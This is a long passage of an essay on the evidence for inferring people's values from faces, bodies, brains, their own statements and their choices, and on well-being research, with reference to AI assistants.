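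Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, point out that scientists usually test what facial expressions reveal by comparing them with people's reports of their own feelings. The alternatives are a scientist's guess about what a snake or an electric shock will make people feel, or the opinion of observers. So when a company calls its face-reading software accurate, it means the software agrees with somebody's judgement.

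Facial expressions are weak evidence of what someone feels, though they are better than chance. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each of which is supposed to have its own expression. The largest analysis they cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of the episodes in which they had the emotion, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion was 0.31.

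We also need to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry, and most studies don't report it. Suppose a user is angry in 50 of every 1,000 moments and scowls in 22% of them, which makes 11 angry scowls. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments because she is concentrating, that adds about 48 scowls, and fewer than one scowl in five means anger. If she scowls in only 1% of those other moments, slightly more than half of her scowls mean anger. A program that treats scowls as anger could be nearly useless or moderately useful, depending on how often she scowls when she isn't angry.

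Smiles are also imperfect evidence of what someone feels. The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips, is often considered sincere, but people can also make it on purpose. In two studies, researchers observed judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether fighters were facing an audience predicted the smile better than their reported happiness did.

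Faces may seem so readable partly because people know the stereotypes. When researchers ask volunteers in different countries to pose an emotion, the poses match the expected expressions much better than spontaneous faces do. Professional actors' expressions vary more. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) used machine learning to analyze photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and distinctive expressions. Human raters also judged the same photograph differently when they knew the scenario.

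Newer systems aren't limited to six fixed expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used neural networks to relate faces to emotional experience in 45,231 videos of people reacting, with participants from North America, Europe and Japan. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, so faces carry more information than the old categories captured. This is encouraging for the science of reading faces, but it doesn't show how often an assistant would be right about a particular user at a particular moment. For that, the assistant would need to know the user and what she was doing, as the raters of the actors did.

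The faces of rats in Berridge's experiments are more reliable evidence than those of judo champions, because his group knew exactly what was in the rat's mouth and only had to tell pleasure from disgust. Software using a phone camera has to infer both what a person feels and what she feels it about, and people also use their faces to communicate or just to be polite.

### Reading the body and the brain

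Body sensors avoid the problem of politeness, because few people can control how much their palms sweat. But heart rate and sweating show arousal better than they show whether it is pleasant, so it's hard to tell from a racing pulse whether someone watching a film is delighted or frightened.

Brain scans come closer to measuring how a person evaluates an option. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) scanned people while they looked at pictures of food without choosing anything, and later had them choose. A statistical model could use the earlier brain activity to predict choices outside its training data, for both new foods and new groups of people, accurately enough to show that the approach is feasible. This could help where choices are missing or untrustworthy. But the model was trained to predict choices, so it will also predict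 any mistakes that people regularly make.

People's brain activity can even predict what strangers will choose. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans of 37 people considering crowdfunding projects and 40 people considering videos. They then collected choices about the same projects from 2,956 internet users and about the same videos from 992. The scanned people's choices didn't significantly predict popularity online, explaining about 10% of the differences among projects and less than 1% among videos. A model based on their brain activity explained 25% for projects and 22% for videos. Nearly all of the model's predictive power came from the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds early when someone considers an option.

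The result held even for the internet users who were least like the people in the scanner. To explain this, Genevsky and colleagues propose that a choice begins with a quick emotional response that most people share, which each person then combines with her own memories and circumstances. Activity in a region behind the forehead that seems to handle this later stage predicted the choices of the people in the scanner, but not those of the internet users.

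A film studio mainly needs the shared response. An assistant to one person also needs the part that is particular to her, since her memories and circumstances are much of what makes her values her own. The shared response may also reflect what people want more than what they like. The nucleus accumbens is a main target of dopamine, and when drugs cause dopamine surges there, the surges track how much people want the drug but correlate poorly with how much they like it. The forecasts may therefore show which videos attract people, including videos they wouldn't much enjoy.

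### Which errors better sensors would fix

Better sensors would fix mistakes about what a person is feeling. An assistant could stop reading concentration as anger, and it could notice distress in someone with alexithymia. Better sensors would help most with people who can't answer questions at all, such as infants and some people with advanced dementia, because their feelings may be the best evidence anyone has of what they value.

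Knowing what someone feels doesn't reveal what caused the feeling. In an experiment that Berridge describes, thirsty people saw happy, angry or neutral faces that flashed by too quickly for them to notice. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. But when they were given a fruit drink, those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of it, and would have paid more for it, than those who had seen neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect, so the faces hadn't just made everyone more excited. A perfect sensor might have caught the small positive reaction that the ratings missed, but an assistant would still have attributed it to the drink. To avoid that mistake, it would need a record of what the person had seen beforehand. The same applies when someone produces the feeling on purpose, as shops do with music.

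Phobias raise a different difficulty, because the sensor would correctly detect the fear. A person with a snake phobia may fear a snake she knows is harmless as much as a dangerous one. Whether an assistant should keep her away from the zoo or help her find a therapist depends on what she thinks of her fear, and the assistant can't learn that by measuring the fear more precisely.

Feelings also fade as people get used to things. One explanation comes from opponent-process theory, which psychologists developed largely to explain addiction. On this theory, a drug's pleasant effect sets off an unpleasant counter-reaction, which grows with repetition until the same dose gives less pleasure. Robinson and Berridge doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, but something similar happens with many ordinary goods. Suppose a man moved to a quiet street ten years ago and no longer notices the quiet.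 A sensor would detect hardly any pleasure from it, yet he would be furious if the city built a highway past his window. A hedonist can reply that the low reading is no mistake, since the man now gets little pleasure from the quiet. On the other theories of well-being, his present feelings understate how much the quiet is worth to him, and it would be better to ask how he would feel about losing it.

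Some values never produce much feeling. The diner in Mexico raised her opinion of escamoles when she heard they were healthy, but felt nothing at the time. Someone may be mildly bored while signing a will that protects her children for the next thirty years. An assistant that ranked what matters to her by how strongly she felt at the time would place the will below a video that made her laugh.

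## What people's own statements can reveal

The parent who was bored while signing her will could explain in one sentence why she signed it. An observer could not tell from her face or her signature that she was thinking of her children.

People make several kinds of statement about what matters to them, and each can mislead in a different way. "I'd rather have the aisle seat than the window" states a preference between options, which an airline can check by offering both. "I'm glad my sister moved back to town" expresses approval of a state of affairs, which the speaker may have had no say in. Answers to survey questions about life satisfaction express this kind of approval. "I took the early train because I hate rushing" gives a reason, which is a claim about what caused a choice. The speaker could be wrong about the cause even if she does prefer the early train. "Family comes first" states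 a general value, which is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify, for example, how much overtime the speaker would give up for family.

An assistant can hardly learn some things without asking. Erna's host could have found out why she left the last apple by asking her. People can also state conditions. "Don't wake me unless it's the hospital" makes an exception for a call that may never come, and a record of ordinary nights wouldn't reveal that exception. People can also have views on outcomes they have never faced. A healthy man can say whether he would want to stay on a ventilator if he had no chance of waking up. He has made no choices that bear on this, and he won't be able to make any by the time it matters.

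In principle, a person can state in one sentence a preference that determines any number of future choices, while a short list of past choices always fits many different preferences. In practice, people leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveler would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

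### Reasons

Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

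A less famous experiment in the same article is better evidence about where such explanations come from. In it, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Nisbett and Wilson cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect. If the readers had looked inward to find out what moved them, they should have done better than people who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly have caused them.

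Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in some of the studies the hidden influence may only have tipped a choice that people had otherwise explained correctly. They also acknowledged looking for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

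*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings study. On this view, introspection is awareness of one's own deciding, not of what caused the decision. A shopper might accurately report that she felt each pair and thought the last one was softest, without knowing that its place in the row made it seem so. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an assistant much. If she says she chose the stockings for their softness, the assistant will look for soft stockings, and it will have learned something false about how she came to like that pair.

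*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to Nisbett and Wilson. Participants made 100 choices, each between two hypothetical rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones and 0 would mean no relation. In a study of real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, the average was 0.57.

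Most decision scientists did not expect these figures. The 147 who read a description of the housing task predicted an average of 0.44, and only three predicted as much as 0.80. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and were paid for guessing her weights accurately, but their guesses were clearly less accurate than her own. So people seem to have known something that an outsider couldn't see, rather than just working out their weights from their choices.

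About half of the participants in the housing studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between a third and a half described their method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires that Morris and colleagues tried, including those about how insightful people feel, predicted who would do well.

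The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and everything that could matter was labeled on the screen. Real decisions are messier. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, cites typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights that researchers had measured in different ways, such as by asking people and by analyzing their choices. Still, the two bodies of evidence are compatible. People can often say how much size mattered to them in choosing a home, because they thought about it, but not how much the order of the viewings mattered, because nobody thinks about that. An assistant should therefore trust a user's reasons a good deal when they concern things she was deliberately weighing, and remember that her reasons will leave out influences she would find ridiculous.

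### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations one at a time in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it.

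Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that something had been wrong raised the figure to no more than 26%. Most people gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the original face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

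The trick also works on moral opinions, which people care about more than which stranger's photograph they picked. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A slip of paper then stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the new position. Participants accepted 31% of the reversals even where their ratings had been the most extreme. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Politically active people did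 notice reversals more often when the statements were about current controversies than when they were about abstract principles. This is a reason to trust people's statements about particular issues they follow more than their statements of general values.

Detection rates vary widely between studies. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerized replication in Singapore, found that participants noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. They also came to prefer the faces they had supposedly chosen, for minutes but not for days or weeks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 alterations. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election to put them in the opposite camp,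 and participants detected at most 22% of the changes. The Swedish study also reported shifts in how people intended to vote, but in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such shifts in Argentina. The Argentine participants were less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they didn't detect the change.

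That last result suggests that people may notice a swap without saying anything. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people choosing between color photographs on a computer. Eight of the 30 trials were swaps. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% once they knew about them. The ten people who had never objected identified almost seven of the eight on average, and nine of them said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant was visibly startled by the wrong picture, said "Huh?", and then explained why it was the better one. People's pupils also widened when the wrong photograph appeared, whether or not they spoke up.

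The evidence is weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Another 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps but could identify only 43% afterwards. Since people objected far more often in both of these experiments than in 2005, we can't use them to work out how many of the Swedish participants had noticed without saying so. Hall and his co-authors also reply that people who had accepted a reversal seemed truly surprised when they learned about the trick, which would be odd if they had known all along.

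Politeness probably explains part of the effect. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. This suggests that people who trust an assistant may be especially slow to correct it. Suppose an assistant tells its user, "You mentioned that you prefer mornings", when she had said evenings. She may not notice, or may assume that the assistant has its reasons. Either way, her going along with it is poor evidence that she prefers mornings, even if she explains what she likes about them.

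### When asking why changes the answer

Timothy Wilson, who had run the stocking study with Nisbett, later asked whether giving reasons could damage the preference itself. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of degree and their career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, chose one to take home.

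Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a caller who didn't know which group each woman had been in asked whether she still had her poster, whether it was on the wall, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it and what she would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied on these measures combined.

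Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons give whichever ones are easiest to put into words. It's easier to say that a cat is funny than to say what is good about water lilies. They think these reasons shift the person's preference toward the cat until their usual taste returns. That would fit with both groups liking their chosen posters about equally at first. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the other women who took one. The groups are too small to settle this, because the caller reached only six of the women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

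An earlier study, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), found something similar with food. Forty-nine students tasted strawberry jams, and those who analyzed their reactions agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. Wilson and colleagues later admitted that agreement with experts is a weak standard, since there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts don't. It is better to ask people later how they feel about their own choice.

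The effect probably depends on how much people know. In another of Wilson's studies, giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. So an assistant helping a novice pick a picture might do better to ask which one she likes without asking why. If she's choosing an apartment, the assistant should ask for reasons, because it needs information like "it has to be near my mother."

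### What people say they would pay

Statements are also less reliable when people have nothing at stake in making them. People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually do, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. A woman who tells a survey-taker that she would pay $10 a month for an app that blocks short videos doesn't have to pay it. She may want to encourage the developer, or she may be picturing herself well rested and forgetting what else she could buy with $10. The bias matters most for things nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake, because a survey may be the only way to find out how much people value them.

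The usual remedy is to give her answer real consequences. A researcher asks for the highest price she would pay for the blocker, then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her answer, she has to buy the blocker at the drawn price. Otherwise, she can't buy it.

| Her answer | Price drawn | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | She pays $8 for something worth $6 to her and loses $2 |
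| $4 | $5 | She can't buy, and misses a gain of $1 |
| $6 | $8 | She can't buy, and is right not to |
| $6 | $5 | She buys, and gains $1 |

When a buyer's answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, she can't do better than to tell the truth. Nobody can sell one person a cleaner lake, but a survey can ask for a yes or no vote on a cleanup that would add a fixed sum to everyone's taxes, and explain that the government will take the result into account. A voter who believes this has a reason to vote no if she thinks the cleanup isn't worth the tax. Answers that people expect to have consequences tend to be closer to what they actually pay. For the same reason, the $4.20 that participants in the phone study gave up for a time-limit tool is more convincing than the same figure from a questionnaire.

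People are more careful and honest when their statements have consequences, but consequences don't give them knowledge they lack. A man who writes down his wishes about being put on a ventilator has good reason to be honest, since doctors may act on them, but he still has to guess what he would want.

### Choices against instructions

Ellis and Huang compared choices and statements as ways of telling an AI agent what a person prefers, in an experiment where both had consequences. They recruited American adults online in early 2026. Their final sample was 267 people, after they excluded 23 who had pasted text into their answers and six whose answers were useless (one wrote only "select A").

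Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Some choices were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Others were hard, with similar averages and more possible outcomes. The rest, which Ellis and Huang call behavioral, tested for a reversal that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. A person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so under the standard theory of rational choice her preference shouldn't change.

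Participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose among similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would be the test. Each participant had a reason to take every task seriously, because her bonus could depend on her new choices, on those of an agent that had seen her old ones, or on those of an agent that had read her instructions. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

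| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Two hard choices, or two behavioral ones, did about as well as the instructions. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable and appeared for every type of question, but it is less than half a question out of 13. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so the agent learned about as much from the choices as the standard method does.

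Ellis and Huang blame the gap on people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Claude's instructions did significantly better than the participants' own and about as well as the raw choices. They were also more than six times as long, and used the term expected value where people wrote about the "highest" prize or the best "chance". This shows that words can convey the information. But Claude's instructions were a summary of the choices, so it isn't surprising that they predicted about as well. A more articulate participant might have written something quite different, including things her 13 choices didn't reveal. The result also depends on the model. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and acted on them, the score was 71%, no better than with people's own.

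Individual results varied a lot around the average. The agent that saw a person's choices did better for 46% of people, the agent that read their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, since a single question moves a person's score by almost eight points, but one pattern seems to be more than luck. Each extra Allais-type reversal in a person's first 13 choices went with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent that read instructions and 2.6 points for the one that saw choices. For people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Perhaps people with complicated attitudes to risk find them harder to describe than to act on.

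Before making the new choices, each participant also decided which of the two agents should act for her. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they misjudged the agents and were not just careless. However, nobody could be expected to predict which agent would do better when the difference was a single question. A user's confidence that she can explain what she wants is therefore weak evidence that she can.

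An assistant will often have both a user's choices and her instructions, and Ellis and Huang looked at what happens when the two conflict. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions. On those questions, a third agent that had both the choices and the instructions sided with the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so only 49% of the time on the questions where its own agents disagreed. Whether an assistant follows a user's instructions or her past choices may therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

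The experiment can't show whether a person's choices or her statements should take priority when they conflict. It scores an agent by how well it predicts her later choices, which assumes that those choices are right. That assumption is reasonable for many lotteries, where a person's preference may be nothing more than what she would pick after a moment's thought. It is less reasonable for the reversals. Suppose a participant writes that shrinking both chances equally should never change the agent's choice, and then reverses in both sets of lotteries. An agent that copies her reversals will score better than one that follows her statement, even though the Ohio State students who saw their own inconsistencies often preferred to correct their choices.

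Ellis and Huang leave such conflicts to future research, including cases where people are biased toward the present or say what sounds good. They note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear, which makes it hard to evaluate an agent at all. The woman with the phone is one such case. On every night she stayed up, an agent that had seen her sixty taps would score higher on this test than an agent she had told at lunch to get her to bed by midnight.

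## What the measurement of well-being has shown

Researchers who measure well-being have compared what people choose with how they feel and how they rate their lives, to see whether people's choices are good for them. Economists have worked with such ratings for about half a century, which makes this the longest attempt to compare choice, feeling and report in the same people.

### Adding up moments

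In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that economists have used the word "utility" for two things. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

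To value an experience longer than a moment, Kahneman and his co-authors start from ratings of how good or bad each moment feels. They set conditions for the total: adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad must leave it unchanged, making a moment better must never lower it, and replacing one part of the experience with a better part must raise it. They prove that anyone who accepts these conditions has to value an experience by adding up its moments, after converting the ratings to a suitable scale, since a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as a pain rated 4.

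The order of the moments then makes no difference, and duration counts in full. An evening with five minutes of delight and an hour of mild discomfort is worth having only if the delight is more than twelve times as intense as the discomfort.

The condition about swapping parts is the easiest to doubt. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so its value seems to depend on what came before. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the tennis changes how the walk feels, and that the ratings will reflect this. Their reply accounts for fatigue, but it won't satisfy someone who would rather have a life that starts badly and improves than one with the same moments in reverse.

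Their method applies only where a "separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they didn't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. A painful medical procedure is plausibly such a case, and much of their evidence comes from pain.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman and three co-authors published the best-known experiment in 1993, in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Each participant held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. The last 30 seconds still hurt, but for most people they hurt less. The participants then chose which trial to repeat.

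The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so anyone choosing by total pain would repeat the short one. But 22 of the 32 participants (69%) chose to repeat the long one, as did 65% of a second group of 37.

This seems to happen because people judge a past episode by averaging its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. For 21 of the participants, pain fell noticeably during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 on a 14-point scale to 4.4. If their pain was at its worst just before the water warmed, the short trial scores 8.5 by this rule and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2, or 6.45. Seventeen of these 21 chose the long trial, compared with five of the eleven who noticed little improvement.

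These choices don't seem to reflect a preference for good endings, because nearly everyone picked the shorter trial when researchers described such trials side by side. Most participants also knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose from memory.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked colonoscopy patients in Toronto to rate their pain every minute. The procedures varied greatly in length, but length had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad patients later said the procedure had been. The average of the worst and final pain ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with that later judgment.

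*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports a later trial with 682 patients. In half of the examinations, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after they had finished. This made the procedure longer but its last moments milder (1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5). These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, 4.4 against 4.9. About half of all patients returned for another colonoscopy over the following years. The odds of returning were about 40% higher after the longer procedure, though that result was only just statistically significant.

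In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should do this. It causes patients more pain, but they judge the episode less bad. Someone who adds up the pain of each moment will say no, while someone who trusts the patient's verdict will say yes. A doctor might also have a reason to do it that doesn't depend on this dispute, since patients who are willing to come back are more likely to have a cancer found early.

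Duration neglect has held up better than the special importance of peaks and endings. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's later evaluations, and essentially no effect of duration. But the average of all the moments predicted those evaluations about as well. People's later evaluations may therefore reflect how pleasant an experience was on average but hardly reflect how long it lasted.

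The evidence from daily life is also mixed. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, had 1,889 people rate their well-being several times a day for four weeks. Peaks and endings influenced how people looked back more than they would in an average, but how much more depended on the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three countries in which the average weighted by duration best predicted how people evaluated whole days, and people largely ignored how the day had ended.

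Suppose that on Sunday an assistant asks the woman with the phone how her late nights went. She may think of the funniest clip and of last night, so the assistant probably won't learn much from her answer about how many hours felt flat. It would do better to ask about those hours separately.

### Satisfaction and happiness

Most well-being research relies on a few survey questions, because collecting ratings of every moment is expensive. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists the wording that the main surveys use. Britain's statistics office, for example, asks "how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and "how happy did you feel yesterday?", both on a scale from 0 to 10. The first question asks for a judgement about one's life, and the second for a memory of affect. The mother of a newborn could reasonably answer 9 to the first and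 4 to the second, so people who say they are satisfied with their lives may not be happy. Gallup uses neither "satisfied" nor "happy" and asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and the best possible life for them.

Kahneman was still arguing for experience in 2005, when he and Sugden explored basing economic appraisal on it (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005). Their reason was that people make systematic errors when they forecast how they will feel. People underestimate how far they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. Kahneman and Sugden proposed measuring experience with the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over a day activity by activity and report how they felt during each.

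Kahneman later left happiness research. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes his explanation from a 2018 interview: "I don't think that people maximize happiness in that sense." He thought they wanted to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads them in a completely different direction. This is a claim about what people want, so it doesn't affect his measurements of pain. It also doesn't prove that satisfaction is what is good for them, because a hedonist can agree with Kahneman about what people pursue and still think they are pursuing the wrong thing.

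### Choosing what will make you happy

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) asked respondents which option they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life. If people seek only the kind of well-being these surveys measure, the two answers should match even when people's forecasts are wrong, because the study compares choices with expected rather than actual well-being.

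The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone and 633 Cornell students. Each respondent saw only some of the 13 scenarios. One scenario compared a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that pays $140,000 and allows six.

| Answers about the two jobs | Denver patients | Telephone sample | Cornell students |
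|---|---|---|---|
| Same job for both questions | 87% | 92% | 76% |
| Sleep for well-being, money for choice | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Money for well-being, sleep for choice | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.)

Across all the scenarios and groups, choice matched predicted well-being 83% of the time on average. That is a strong relationship, but the figure depends on which scenarios people saw. Cornell students choosing between a free apple and a free orange gave mismatched answers only 5% of the time. Some Denver patients chose between a $40,000 career as an artist with a lasting legacy and a better-paid career as a commercial artist without one. When the second career paid $42,000, 3% gave mismatched answers, and when it paid $80,000, 17% did. A respondent whose answers match may not have been offered enough to give up some happiness.

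Mismatches also ran in a consistent direction. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time with friends, a shorter commute or a visit home at Thanksgiving, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. The survey can't establish whether choices or happiness should be the standard. Happiness surveys understate what income is worth to people if the standard is choice, whereas people give up too much sleep for money if it is happiness.

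To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues had the Cornell students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. They estimated how strongly each rating was associated with choice, holding the others constant. A one-point increase in a student's own predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.46-point increase on the six-point choice scale. The next largest increases were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Status seemed to attract students even when they didn't expect it to make them happier.

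Happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in students' choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. The other aspects mattered more in decisions like the ones students had named as important in their own lives. For a choice between following a passion and pursuing a practical career, adding them raised the share from 24% to 37%. An assistant that relies on predicted happiness will therefore do well with minor choices, such as what to order for lunch, but less well with major ones, such as helping someone choose a profession.

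When the students looked back at their mismatches between choice and predicted happiness, only 7% called them mistakes, though 23% expected to regret them. Many respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose. This meta-preference differed from their choice in 28% of cases, more often than predicted happiness did. Purpose and the other factors still influenced choice when these cases were left out, so lapses of self-control don't seem to explain the result.

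A better reason for caution is that the choices were hypothetical, so the study mostly compares two things people say. Another is that the gaps were usually smaller when different people answered the two questions, and in three of the ten student scenarios they changed direction. Asking the same person both questions may have prompted her to think about how the questions differ.

The same team later studied how medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, a choice with real consequences. UCLA Anderson Review reports that students from 23 schools ranked their options in order of expected happiness or satisfaction about 70 to 80% of the time. Some gave up happiness for prestige or for a city their spouse preferred. Students prepare for this decision for years, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the remaining 20 to 30%.

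### What people have in mind

A man who rates his happiness 6 out of 10 could be thinking of this week, the next few years or his whole life, and he may or may not be including his children. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked people what they had in mind when they answered standard happiness questions. Their accounts differed from what researchers had assumed, and varied by question and social group. UCLA Anderson Review adds that unemployed people focus on their present misery, while older people include more of their lives. Many people count their family and friends however researchers word the question.

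These differences can change what a government should do. Suppose losing a job lowers people's ratings by as much as losing $30,000 of income. If the ratings describe how life is going at the moment, unemployment costs each person $30,000 once, but if the ratings describe life as a whole, making up for it would take about $30,000 every year. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found researchers making different assumptions of this kind about the same data.

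Small changes in wording brought people's interpretations closer to what researchers intended, so clearer wording can prevent some of the confusion. An assistant also has an advantage over a survey because it can ask, "Do you mean this week or in general?"

People answer even a clear question differently depending on what surrounds it. In the 2010 study, own happiness had by far the largest weight, though its weight fell from 0.46 to 0.31 in one version of the questionnaire. In another study by the team, people chose between small improvements in pairs of things from a list of 136, and feeling happy did not rank especially high. This apparent conflict may arise because people who see "happiness" in a long list beside health, family and purpose take it to mean only the cheerfulness left over after everything else.

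### Can anyone compare average happiness?

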